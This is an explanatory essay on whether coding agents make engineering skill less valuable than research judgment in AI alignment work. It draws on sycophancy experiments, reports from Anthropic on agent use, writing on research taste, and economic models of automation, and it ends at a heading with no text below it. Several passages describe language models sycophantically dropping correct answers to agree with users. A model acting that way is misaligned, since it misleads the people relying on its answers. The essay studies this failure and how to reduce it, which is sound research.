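# Whether engineering skill is losing value relative to research judgment in AI alignment work

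## Alignment research and the people who do it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as intended and checking whether they do. Most of it now consists of experiments on language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing writing and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For each experiment, people have to decide what to test and what the outcome means, and the test has to be built and run. AI systems have recently taken over much of the building, and people in the field disagree about whether this makes skill at building less valuable.

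### An experimental field

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, part of Arb Research's yearly mapping of the field, uses "AI safety" to mean technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Most alignment research fits that definition. It includes training methods that adjust a model's behaviour, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), and mathematical work on idealised agents, which doesn't require an AI model.

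Alignment research turned to experiment around May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. Some of the problems that researchers feared in later, stronger systems might already be present in it, so people who had only been able to predict what might go wrong could now look for it. Andy Jones, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021) that the field had acquired "an empirical subfield" as a result.

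*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, meaning scores that a program computes, and 1.7% were alignment theory. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72%. Silva criticizes the reliance on automated metrics because it leaves out evidence from people whom AI systems harm, but the figures also describe how alignment researchers spend their time.

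Conference proceedings miss work that appears only as forum posts, where theory may be better represented. Arb Research's map includes such posts, and its nine theory agendas together list 65 items, roughly 8% of the map's 800 or so links. That is several times the share in conference proceedings, but still small.

### One project, from question to interpretation

A standard example of an alignment problem is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to go along with a user's view even when the view is wrong. It is easy to describe and fairly easy to measure, but it persists. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of openly available models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every version that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, would drop its answer when the user objected.

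In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a training method makes a model less sycophantic. They did this work at Google DeepMind shortly before coding agents existed.

Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions more often as the models got bigger, for no reason anyone could readily name. They did so even more after instruction tuning, which is extra training on following instructions. This led researchers to ask whether a small amount of further training could teach a model that the truth of a claim does not depend on what the user thinks of it.

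The experiment had to separate deference from ignorance, because a model that agrees with a false statement may be deferring to the user or may simply lack the right answer. Wei and colleagues therefore wrote 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and tested the models on each one twice, first alone and then with an endorsement from a user introduced as a mathematics professor. All but the smallest model rejected the sums almost every time when they appeared alone. With the endorsement, all of the models tended to switch to agreeing. Ignorance could not explain the change in the larger models, since they had rejected the same sums without the endorsement.

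To build the training data, the team took 17 public datasets of labelled text and turned the labels into true or false claims (for instance, that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment). A script attached an invented person to each claim, with a name, an age, a university and an opinion that might be right or wrong. The correct response depended only on whether the claim was true. The team then removed the opinions from 100,000 examples, asked each model about the bare claims, and discarded every example that the model got wrong. They reasoned that a model with no idea whether a claim is true can only learn to guess, rather than to hold to the truth under pressure.

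The training run itself was short. Wei and colleagues mixed the new examples with ordinary instruction data in a five-to-one ratio and fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the mixture. This took about 20 minutes on 64 specialised chips for the smallest model, which had 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, which had 540 billion.

They tested the models again on the sums, and on three sets of opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. On the opinion questions, every model now repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. On the sums, the larger models almost always kept to the right answer, whatever the user thought.

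The smallest model instead began to agree with the false sums every time. It had shown one of the bigger improvements on the opinion questions, 8.8%, so anyone who had looked only at those would have counted it a success. Wei and colleagues suspected that it had been guessing, which would have made the filter useless. They repeated the training with the filter at different strengths, leaving out the largest model to save on computing costs. One mid-sized model behaved erratically without the filter and almost perfectly with it, while the smallest failed at every setting. These results fit their explanation but do not rule out others, and the team left the small models for future work.

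The research loop is this cycle of choosing a question, designing an experiment, building it, running it and interpreting the result. Interpreting the result often raises the next question, as it did with the smallest model. Implementation means the building and running steps (code, data, training runs, debugging).

### What people did in 2022 and what agents do now

In 2022 people did all of this by hand. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe the old routine for fixing a safety problem: a person identified the risk, defined the behaviour they wanted, built datasets and fine-tuned the model, often repeating the process several times. This meant writing the script that filled in the templates, choosing settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model), starting the run, and finding out why it had crashed. Measurement could also require hiring people.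 For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the researchers wanted to learn how often people prefer a truthful answer to a flattering one. They recruited and screened online workers to compare pairs of answers to questions built on 266 common misconceptions, and collected five judgments for each, 1,330 in total.

A coding agent is an AI model that takes a goal in ordinary language, reads the existing files, and writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code much as people did at any other technology firm until 2023. Between 2023 and 2025 they copied short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 agents edited whole files, and current agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

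Zhang and colleagues gave the sycophancy project to such a system. A person supplies one example of the unwanted behaviour, and the agent proposes hypotheses about which kinds of conversation trigger it. For each hypothesis, the agent generates 20 conversations in which the user wrongly rejects a correct answer. It also generates 20 in which the user is right to object, so that the model does not learn to reject every objection. It sets some hypotheses aside for testing and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Over 30 rounds, it adjusts the training settings based on the scores. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers.

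Training reduced the failure rate of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, from 68% to 42% on an outside test of sycophancy, with almost no loss of general ability. On the kinds of conversation that the agent had invented and held back, the rate was 5.3%. The two tests differ, so some gap is expected, but one this wide leaves open how much the training reduced sycophancy in general and how much it did so only in conversations like those the agent invented.

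They also tried the training data from Wei and colleagues' project, and it did worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent's data are more comprehensive, but the older data may instead have targeted a different behaviour. In the older data the user states an opinion at the outset, whereas in the agent's conversations the user mostly objects to an answer already given. Yao and colleagues found that these two behaviours have different origins, since models defer to a claim in the prompt even before post-training, while giving in to an objection mostly appears after it. The experiment's scores don't settle which explanation is right. To find out, a researcher would have to think of the distinction first and then design a test for it.

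Other tools automate single steps. Anthropic's *Petri* uses an agent to hold many simulated conversations with a model, then scores and summarises the model's behaviour, so checking a hunch takes minutes of a person's time. Anthropic used a companion tool, Bloom, to produce tests of four behaviours, including a form of sycophancy, and run them on 16 models. This took a few days, including the time spent working out what to test.

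Chen, Wen and Kirchner have gone furthest so far in automating nearly all of the alignment research process. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they built automated alignment researchers, coding agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves. Each agent searches the literature, chooses a method, writes it up, trains a model for half an hour on one chip and submits it for scoring, then repeats the cycle for up to two days. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed followed the approach of Wei and colleagues. People still chose which failures to work on and which tests would count as success, and they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each test before admitting it.

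### Engineers and scientists

Employers usually hire people for alignment research under one of two titles. Research engineers are hired mainly to build and run experiments and the systems they run on, and research scientists mainly to set research questions and lead studies. On the sycophancy project, the scientist would in principle ask whether training can separate truth from opinion, and the engineer would write the data scripts and keep 512 chips in use.

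The line between engineering and research was never sharp in practice. Jones described an older arrangement in which researchers made quick prototypes and handed them to engineers to clean up. With large language models, he argued, the prototype itself needs serious engineering, so there is no longer a natural point for the handoff. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. At Anthropic, some of the purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, the plots that show how training is going, and one of the purest researchers spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs call one another over a network. Jones acknowledged that some other organisations kept the distinction. Anthropic has since advertised a single post titled "Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science".

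Jones wrote his post to recruit engineers, arguing that alignment lacked them. He reported that Anthropic's safety work was "limited by a shortage of great engineers", and that several other safety organisations had told him the same about theirs. Experiments on real models ran on custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to work with software that large. His test for applicants was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. It did not cover research ideas. The labs wanted to interview people who could pass it, provided they also had something thoughtful to say about AI and the future.

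A recruiter's post is weak evidence about a whole field, but Jones was not alone in preferring people who get things working. Hughes and Perez report in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* that Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher who mentors newcomers, gives 70% of the weight to "getting ideas to work quickly" when he judges a collaborator. Working that quickly takes more than coding skill, though in 2022 nobody could have done it without coding well.

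Five years after Jones's post, an AI subscription provides part of what he was asking for. Anthropic now says that writing the code and running the experiment take almost no human time, and that people keep an advantage, "for now", in choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. Employers across the field have more mixed views. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical teams still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly, but expected to need fewer junior people for that work within two to five years.

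Some people argue that coding agents now do most of the implementation, so the scarce skill in alignment research is judgment about which problems to choose, how to interpret results and when to stop. Others argue that people come to understand models by building and running experiments on them, and that engineering still limits how fast research moves, so the skill Jones was looking for has kept its value.

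## What engineering skill and research judgment are

In alignment research, engineering skill is the ability to build, run, debug and scale experiments and the systems they run on. Jones asked applicants whether they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library in a few weeks, which takes only some of that skill. Research judgment is the ability to choose problems, decide next steps, interpret results and know when to stop. Both consist of several abilities, and a person may have some of them without the rest.

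### The parts of engineering skill

Writing code is the most visible part of engineering. On the sycophancy project, it included the script that attached invented people to true and false claims. Debugging, which means finding out why a program crashes or misbehaves, can easily take longer. Anthropic gives an example in *When AI builds itself*, where a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. A coding agent used the same process of elimination an engineer would, going through the running jobs and testing one setting at a time until it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash on purpose and confirmed that a fix worked. The whole process took about two hours, where two or three days would have been normal.

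In a large training run, someone has to divide the work among hundreds of chips, save the model often enough that one failed chip doesn't lose days of work, and notice early when training is going wrong. Engineering skill also includes system design, which means deciding how the parts of a codebase fit together. A good design lets researchers run the next experiment by changing a setting instead of writing a new program.

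The skill of knowing which details break an experiment is harder to see from outside. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the grading program may cut off long answers. With either error, the run still finishes normally but produces a wrong number.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who helped to found Anthropic, calls the engineering side of research "technique, or execution" in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He compares it to a chemist's handling of vials and pipettes. In machine learning, it ranges from training models and managing programs that run across many computers to small habits in a code editor. Olah thinks people learn it best by pair programming, in which two people write code together, because so much of it is hard to pass on in any other way. People often say that research taste can't be written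 down, and Olah's account suggests that the same is true of much engineering skill.

### The parts of research judgment

Wei and colleagues needed judgment at several points. They had to choose a problem and then find a decisive test, one where the rival explanations predict different results. The false sums were such a test, because only the deference explanation predicted that the professor's endorsement would change the answers. After the smallest model got worse, the team had to pick a next step, work out how far the new results supported their explanation, and decide when to stop.

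Anthropic gives a shorter list of what research taste and judgment include: knowing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end. It leaves out designing the test, although the results of a badly designed test can't be trusted.

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah observes that many researchers start on a problem more by circumstance than by choice and then find it hard to leave. He suggests that every year or two they spend a week or two listing the other directions open to them and ask what they would work on if they were starting from scratch. Andy Matuschak, in a reply that Olah reproduces, says he tends to start on an idea as soon as it looks workable, when waiting longer would often have given him a deeper version of it.

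### Research taste

Research taste is the intuitive part of research judgment, a sense, before the experiment, of which ideas will work or matter. *Research Taste*, an entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson in the LessWrong forum's wiki, likewise defines it as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Working researchers use the term more loosely and disagree about how much it covers.

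For Olah, research judgment is roughly the ability to choose good problems. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the same ability in *How to do research*. He ranks it above raw technical skill and says that people develop it by watching which ideas others build on and which they forget.

This way of thinking owes a lot to the mathematician Richard Hamming. In his 1986 lecture *You And Your Research*, he urged scientists to ask what the important problems in their field were, and why they were not working on them. He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, however large its consequences. A way to attack a problem is often a technique, so by this standard a problem's importance depends partly on what people can build.

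Matuschak proposes turning Hamming's question around to ask which problems are the most interesting. Olah likes the question and advises against forcing oneself to work on something that seems important but dull, because people do such work badly. He hopes that a researcher will eventually find the important problems exciting.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses "taste" much more broadly in the 2025 series of posts that includes *My research process*. For him, taste guides every open-ended decision in a project, such as judging whether an anomaly is worth chasing or just noise, or foreseeing that an experiment will be inconclusive. Part of taste is gut feeling. When an experiment is badly designed, for example, Nanda keeps thinking of other explanations for whatever it might show. Taste also includes explicit knowledge, which in interpretability means knowing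 how language models work inside, what earlier studies found and what each technique can reveal. Nanda also includes an understanding of what the field needs, and enough conviction to carry on through setbacks.

Nanda therefore uses "taste" to mean roughly all of research judgment, while Olah uses it for one part. The difference matters when people say that AI models lack taste, because a model might be poor at picking a research agenda and still be good at spotting a confounded experiment.

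#### Whether anyone can teach it

Hamming thought that nobody could put this ability into words. In *Learning to Learn* (1995), the opening lecture of a graduate course, he called it "style" and said he could only offer examples and let the students infer the rest. He compared himself to a running coach, who can criticize a runner's style but can't run the mile for them. He also thought that copying a master would not work, because the future would call for a different style. His boss at Bell Labs, for example, had made his name in network theory with one branch of mathematics. The boss's taste had been good for that earlier period, but he disapproved when Hamming kept using computing machines.

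Hamming denied that anyone could state what style is, but he didn't deny that it could be learned, since he was giving a course intended to develop it.

Nanda is more optimistic that research taste can be put into words. He considers it largely learned and not at all mystical, and he thinks explicit knowledge can explain a gut feeling or overrule it. He thinks taste is hard to learn because feedback is scarce. He compares a new researcher to an untrained neural network, which starts out bad and needs many varied examples. Researchers find out within minutes or hours whether they have written and debugged an experiment correctly, but each lesson about how to prioritise or when to change course takes weeks, and learning whether a research idea was good can take months. Nanda advises beginners to work on the fast skills first and to get feedback on the slower ones from a mentor. He suggests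 that they predict the mentor's answer and reasoning before asking a question, then look closely at whatever surprised them.

Olah also starts from the shortage of feedback. A real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. His best-known exercise is to list research ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from one to ten. He also suggests watching what happens when someone else tries an idea the researcher has had, interviewing colleagues about how they pick problems, and reading the history of science. He expects these exercises to give worse feedback than a real project does, but far more of it.

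A researcher who learns from a mentor's ratings learns the mentor's taste, though, which may be wrong. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, told Olah that most of his mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work had at first struck everyone as useless. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are seldom asked for advice. One of Olah's exercises offers a partial safeguard by having researchers list the ways their community's taste has been wrong in the last few years.

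In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools of thought on expert intuition, agreed that its reliability depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. By that standard, an experienced researcher's hunch about why a training run is failing deserves considerable trust, because the researcher has checked many such hunches. A hunch about which problem will matter in five years deserves less, because feedback takes years to arrive. In alignment research it can take even longer, since some of the problems concern AI systems that nobody has built yet.

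Nanda observes that people generally feel conviction long before their intuitions are correct, so confidence does not help distinguish good judgment from bad. If judgment about problems is now the scarce skill, employers would also find it unusually hard to recognise in an applicant.

### Three levels of task

Anthropic says its employees start by carrying out tasks that someone else has specified. As they gain experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, and the most senior people choose the goals. All three of the company's examples come from engineering, but counterparts in research are easy to find, including some from the work on sycophancy.

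| Level | In engineering (Anthropic's examples) | In research |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a specified task | Fix an export button that doesn't work | Run a given sycophancy test on 16 models |
| Design the approach to a goal | Find out why the network slows down under heavy load | Find out why the smallest model began to accept false sums |
| Choose the goal | Decide what the team should build next quarter | Decide whether sycophancy deserves the next quarter's work |

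The columns separate work meant to produce a working system from work meant to produce knowledge about models. The rows differ in how much someone else has already decided. People who contrast engineering with judgment usually think of the export button as engineering and the choice of a research problem as judgment. These examples differ in both purpose and how much is already decided, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

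Hamming made a distinction much like the one between the rows. He told his students that education is "what, when, and why to do things" and training is how to do them. He valued neither the able technical people he had supervised who applied their methods to the wrong problem, so that others had to undo the work, nor the people he had known who were full of theory but couldn't do anything.

Engineers also distinguish skill from judgment within their own work, and this judgment has nothing to do with choosing research questions. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give the company's model, Claude, work they could easily check, along with a lot of work that bored them. They kept the high-level thinking and the design decisions that required knowledge of the organisation or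 what they called "taste". One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior, with a flaw that only someone with experience would have seen.

In the August 2025 survey, many interviewees said the boundary was shifting. Over the previous six months, designing and planning code had grown from 1% to 10% of the staff's coding-agent use. In the 2026 crash, the engineer delegated still more, giving the agent little more than some text and access to the computers. This was a middle-level task, with a goal but no specified method. But Anthropic still reported large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, in engineering as well as research.

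### Hard cases

Some ordinary pieces of alignment work are difficult to assign to either skill.

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model gives in to objections twice as often as the previous one, but the cause is a formatting bug. The test program left out the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model treated the conversation as a document to continue rather than a request to answer. To find the bug, the researcher prints the exact text the model received and compares it with the format used in training, which is ordinary debugging. But the researcher has to doubt the result first, and deciding which results to trust is generally considered research judgment. That doubt comes from knowing that formatting often breaks experiments, which is engineering knowledge.

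A wrong number is also harder to catch than a crash, because everyone notices tens of thousands of failed jobs, but a doubled rate of sycophancy looks like a discovery. Nanda warns in *My research process* that researchers who are not sceptical enough don't notice the lack: "It just feels like doing research." An agent could probably find the missing marker in minutes once somebody told it to look. Engineering skill and research judgment are hard to separate here, even in principle, because suspecting the result depends on both.

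Choosing a baseline, the result against which researchers compare a new one, combines engineering skill and research judgment differently. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times. Anthropic cautions that this figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left. It prefers to compare the model with a skilled human, who needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times on the same task. Choosing the human as the baseline takes research judgment, because the baseline determines what the result measures. Seeing the need for that baseline takes engineering skill, because it requires recognizing slow code.

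Setting up a good baseline takes both work and judgment. A new training method will easily beat an older one that nobody has tuned, so researchers may have to spend days tuning a method they hope to beat. AI agents can do the tuning, but someone still has to decide when the older method has been tuned enough for a fair comparison, which requires some idea of how well it should perform.

Deciding that an evaluation measures the wrong thing comes closer to pure judgment. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that a typical Anthropic engineer merged per day rose eightfold. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. The count may still be accurate, with no bug to find. The opinion questions in the sycophancy project had a similar weakness. The program that scored them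 worked as intended, but the questions did not reveal what had gone wrong with the smallest model. A researcher needs a clear idea of what sycophancy is to see that such a test falls short, but no particular skill with code. Whether people can form such ideas without running many experiments themselves is a separate question.

Conversely, any employer would class designing tools for a whole team as engineering, but much of it is direction. Whoever designs a testing tool like Petri decides which behaviours it scores by default and what is easy to change. Those choices affect what colleagues test, because people run the experiments that are convenient. A tool may also be the best answer to Hamming's question. Arthur Allshire, who also replied to Olah, said that many researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) make slight changes to algorithms, while the biggest improvements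 have come from better simulators. If he's right, the people with the best taste in that field chose an engineering problem.

### Execution and direction

Hard cases are easier to sort by asking who decides what to do, how to approach it and what counts as finished. Making those decisions is direction, and carrying them out is execution, which includes the small decisions that come up along the way. People can do either regardless of job title. A research engineer who designs a team's tools is mostly directing, while a research scientist who runs a colleague's evaluation on one more model is executing.

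Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies almost the same division to about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. People and agents therefore already divide the work roughly along this line, though Claude does some of the planning too. The sessions came from all sorts of work, so the shares may be different in alignment research.

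The sessions also give some idea of what good direction takes. Anthropic had a model rate how well each user understood the task, not how well they could code. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they could state exactly which rules a script must enforce and catch the case it got wrong. Sessions with novices ended in verified success, backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people with software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

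The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly. But if the pattern is real, directing an agent well depends more on knowing the subject than on knowing how to program.

The accountant's subject is accounting, which people can learn without writing code. In alignment research, the subject is the behaviour of AI models, and Olah warns that nobody develops taste in a field without doing hands-on work in it. The remaining dispute is therefore about execution and direction, in both engineering and research. One side holds that agents are making execution easy, leaving direction as the valuable skill. The other replies that people learn to direct experiments by carrying them out.

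## What it takes for a skill to lose value

People who say engineering skill is losing value may mean that engineers will earn less, that the skill is becoming less scarce, that extra skill adds less to what a team produces, or that the skill counts for less in hiring.

These changes don't always happen together. Neil Thompson, who studies technology and work at MIT, gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers. Their knowledge of local streets was scarce until satellite navigation gave it to everybody. Drivers' wages then fell, but the number of drivers rose. Hiring can also change on its own. An employer might drop its coding test because an agent can now pass it for any applicant, even if good engineers would still do better work than poor ones.

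The dispute in alignment research is mainly about how much more the people on a project would find out if they were slightly better engineers, compared with if they had slightly better judgment. Economists call this gain the marginal product of a skill. Pay and hiring give some evidence about it, but they also depend on how many people apply and on what an employer can see in an interview.

### The four premises

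David Demitri Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, so the main bottleneck is now turning vague concerns about AI into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Agents can help brainstorm precise versions of a concern, but people still have to judge whether a version captures it, and Africa thought in March 2026 that this was unlikely to change within 18 months. Africa concludes that senior researchers with good taste will become more valuable and that the field should stop funding implementation capacity.

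Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. **Implementation is cheap.** Agents build and run experiments well and at little cost.
2. **Judgment is still scarce.** People choose problems and interpret results better than agents do.
3. **The two skills are separable.** People can acquire good judgment, and keep it, without practising implementation.
4. **Judgment is now the bottleneck.** It sets the pace of the research loop.

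If all four conditions hold, engineering skill loses value relative to research judgment. This could happen even if engineers got more done than ever.

The argument that engineering skill is losing value relative to research judgment fails if any of its premises is false. If agents implement badly, people need engineering skill to repair the work. If agents judge as well as people do, research judgment loses value too. If the bottleneck is compute (the supply of chips to run experiments on), an engineer who makes the code run twice as fast may add as much as a scientist who picks better experiments.

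Separability is the least obvious premise. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, models what happens without it, in jobs where doing one task makes a person better at related ones. In the model, automating the first few related tasks has little or no effect on output, because people keep doing some of the work a machine could do to stay good at the work it can't. If researchers learn to spot false results by debugging, they have a reason to keep debugging even when an agent would do it more cheaply. Engineering skill would then keep some of its value as a source of judgment.

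### A 100-hour project

The idea of a bottleneck rests on a point the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967, that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If the part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

A hypothetical alignment project needs 100 hours: 60 of implementation, 25 of judgment and 15 of waiting for compute. In this example, agents make implementation eight times faster. That matches the rise in code per engineer at Anthropic, but the company thinks that figure overstates the real gain, so the example probably assumes too large a speedup.

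| | Before agents | Implementation 8 times faster | Implementation free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 60 hours | 7.5 hours | 0 hours |
| Judgment | 25 hours | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Waiting for compute | 15 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 47.5 hours | 40 hours |
| Overall speedup | – | 2.1-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Judgment's share of the time | 25% | 53% | 63% |
| Saved by someone who needs 20% less time for implementation | 12 hours | 1.5 hours | 0 hours |
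| Saved by someone who needs 20% less time for judgment | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |

Making implementation eight times faster only about doubles the speed of the project, and even instant implementation can't make it more than 2.5 times faster. As the last two rows show, a quick engineer saves more than twice as much time before agents as someone equally quick at judgment, but with agents, the person who is quick at judgment saves more than three times as much as the engineer. The two save the same amount when implementation is 2.4 times faster, because it then takes 25 hours, the same as judgment. A gain much smaller than eightfold is therefore enough to make judgment the more valuable skill.

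Someone who is 20% quicker at judgment saves five hours per project in every case, but those hours matter more when projects are short. In a working year of 2,000 hours, a person could finish 20 projects before agents and about 42 with them. The quicker judge would finish one more project a year before agents and five more with them. Being 20% quicker at implementation adds 2.7 projects before agents and 1.4 with them. In this example, engineering skill loses about half its value in absolute terms, as well as losing value relative to judgment.

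The result depends on whether checking agents' work counts as judgment. Agents create this extra work, and the table leaves it out. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff were producing much more code, and cites this as a case of Amdahl's law. If checking the agent's code took 20 hours in the example, the project would take 67.5 hours. Implementation and checking would together take 27.5 hours, slightly more than judgment. Someone who reads code well would then save about as much time as someone who is quick to choose and interpret experiments.

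Liang (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, using a general model of work with agents. In the model, a task is a long series of decisions, and a fixed share of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants. People have to specify those decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces that an agent can handle. Each kind of effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, so doubling the task doubles the human effort, however good the agent is. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, a much more capable agent cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but effort still doubled whenever the task size did.

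Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. It would fail if agents learned a person's intentions during a task, and it weakens where automatic tests can replace human checking. Liang also describes the human share of the work as judgment, but that share includes correcting an agent's mistakes and splitting a large job into workable pieces, which experienced engineers do well. So even if people are the bottleneck, their research judgment may not be the reason.

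### When the quality of each part matters

Amdahl's law covers only time, but the main benefit of good judgment is that people work on better questions and draw fewer false conclusions. A 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer accounts for quality. It is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kremer multiplied the quality of a product's parts instead of adding it up, because one bad part can ruin a product whose other parts are excellent.

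Suppose a project gives a useful result only if its question and interpretation are sound, which happens half the time, and its implementation is correct, which happens 80% of the time. If the two are independent, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of projects succeed. Better judgment that makes the question and interpretation sound 60% of the time adds eight percentage points to the success rate. The same improvement adds 9.5 points if agents raise the rate of correct implementation to 95%, but only six if they lower it to 60%. Agents therefore make judgment more valuable per project only if they implement more reliably than people did. If they are cheaper but no more reliable, judgment can gain value only because there are more projects.

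Correct implementation matters as much as ever in this model, but there is less room to improve it. An engineer who raised the share of correct implementations from 80% to 95% used to add 7.5 points. If the agent already reaches 95%, an engineer who catches most of the remaining errors and raises the share to 99% adds only 2 points. Engineering skill could recover much of its value if agents turned out to make more silent errors than people think.

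Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automation frees time for the work that remains. Suppose a researcher has ten hours, and each hour spent on a stage adds one point to its quality. Splitting the time equally between judgment and implementation gives an output of 5 × 5 = 25. If an agent takes over implementation at the same quality, the researcher can spend all ten hours on judgment, and the output doubles to 10 × 5 = 50. An agent with a quality of 3 still gives 30. The output stays at 25 if the agent's quality is 2.5, half of what the researcher reached.

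The calculation assumes that twice the time gives twice the quality of judgment. That may be roughly true of a researcher who used to skip control experiments for lack of time. It is much less plausible for choosing a problem, where people mostly lack feedback on earlier choices. The model also assumes that the agent works equally well for everyone, so a person's own engineering skill stops affecting the result once the agent takes over. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people with software jobs succeeded slightly more often than others, which suggests that this second assumption is close to true but not exact.

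Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the remaining tasks become worth more. They also show that firms can automate several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a 2026 essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives one reason for sudden change. A firm gains little from automating one task out of twenty, because it still has to employ someone for the other nineteen, but automating the last remaining task saves the whole salary. A reader summarised what the model implies for professionals as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." For alignment researchers, that loss of value would come when agents became good enough at judgment, so the argument for specialising in judgment holds only while people are better at it.

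Agents may take over some judgment even before then. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model work as a sequence of steps in which a firm can give an unbroken run of steps to AI. The firm may include a step that people do better, because stopping for a human would cost more than the drop in quality. They also find that AI, as currently used, is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. An example from the research loop is choosing the next setting after each training run. A person might choose better, but an agent could try ten settings overnight instead of waiting until morning for the person's answer. Agents are therefore more likely to take over judgment between two automated steps than judgment at the start or end of a project.

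The value of judgment about what to try may also change differently from the value of judgment about what to do with a result. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model a worker who keeps improving a piece of work until no further improvement comes to mind. They call the ability to spot the next improvement "opportunity judgment". A worker who spots one 80% of the time makes four improvements on average, and a worker who spots one 90% of the time makes nine. If a tool raises the net benefit of each improvement from one unit to two, the first worker gains four units on average and the second gains nine. In the model, tools of this kind always make opportunity judgment more valuable.

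Payoff judgment is knowing how to act on a result, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after making a diagnosis. A tool doesn't always make this judgment more valuable. People with a good tool put in less effort themselves, and if they cut back too far, their work may succeed less often than before. Payoff judgment is then worth less because there are fewer successes to use it on. In alignment research, this could happen if researchers stopped checking their agents' experiments and had fewer sound results to interpret.

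Agrawal and colleagues cite as evidence an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer and stronger debaters improve their credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects implementation and the other scores reflect judgment, though the experiment did not measure implementation and judgment separately. In their model, they assume that an AI tool substitutes for skill at implementation, and derive the effect on judgment from that assumption. The model therefore can't show that engineering skill loses value.

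### Whether agents take the easy part or the hard part

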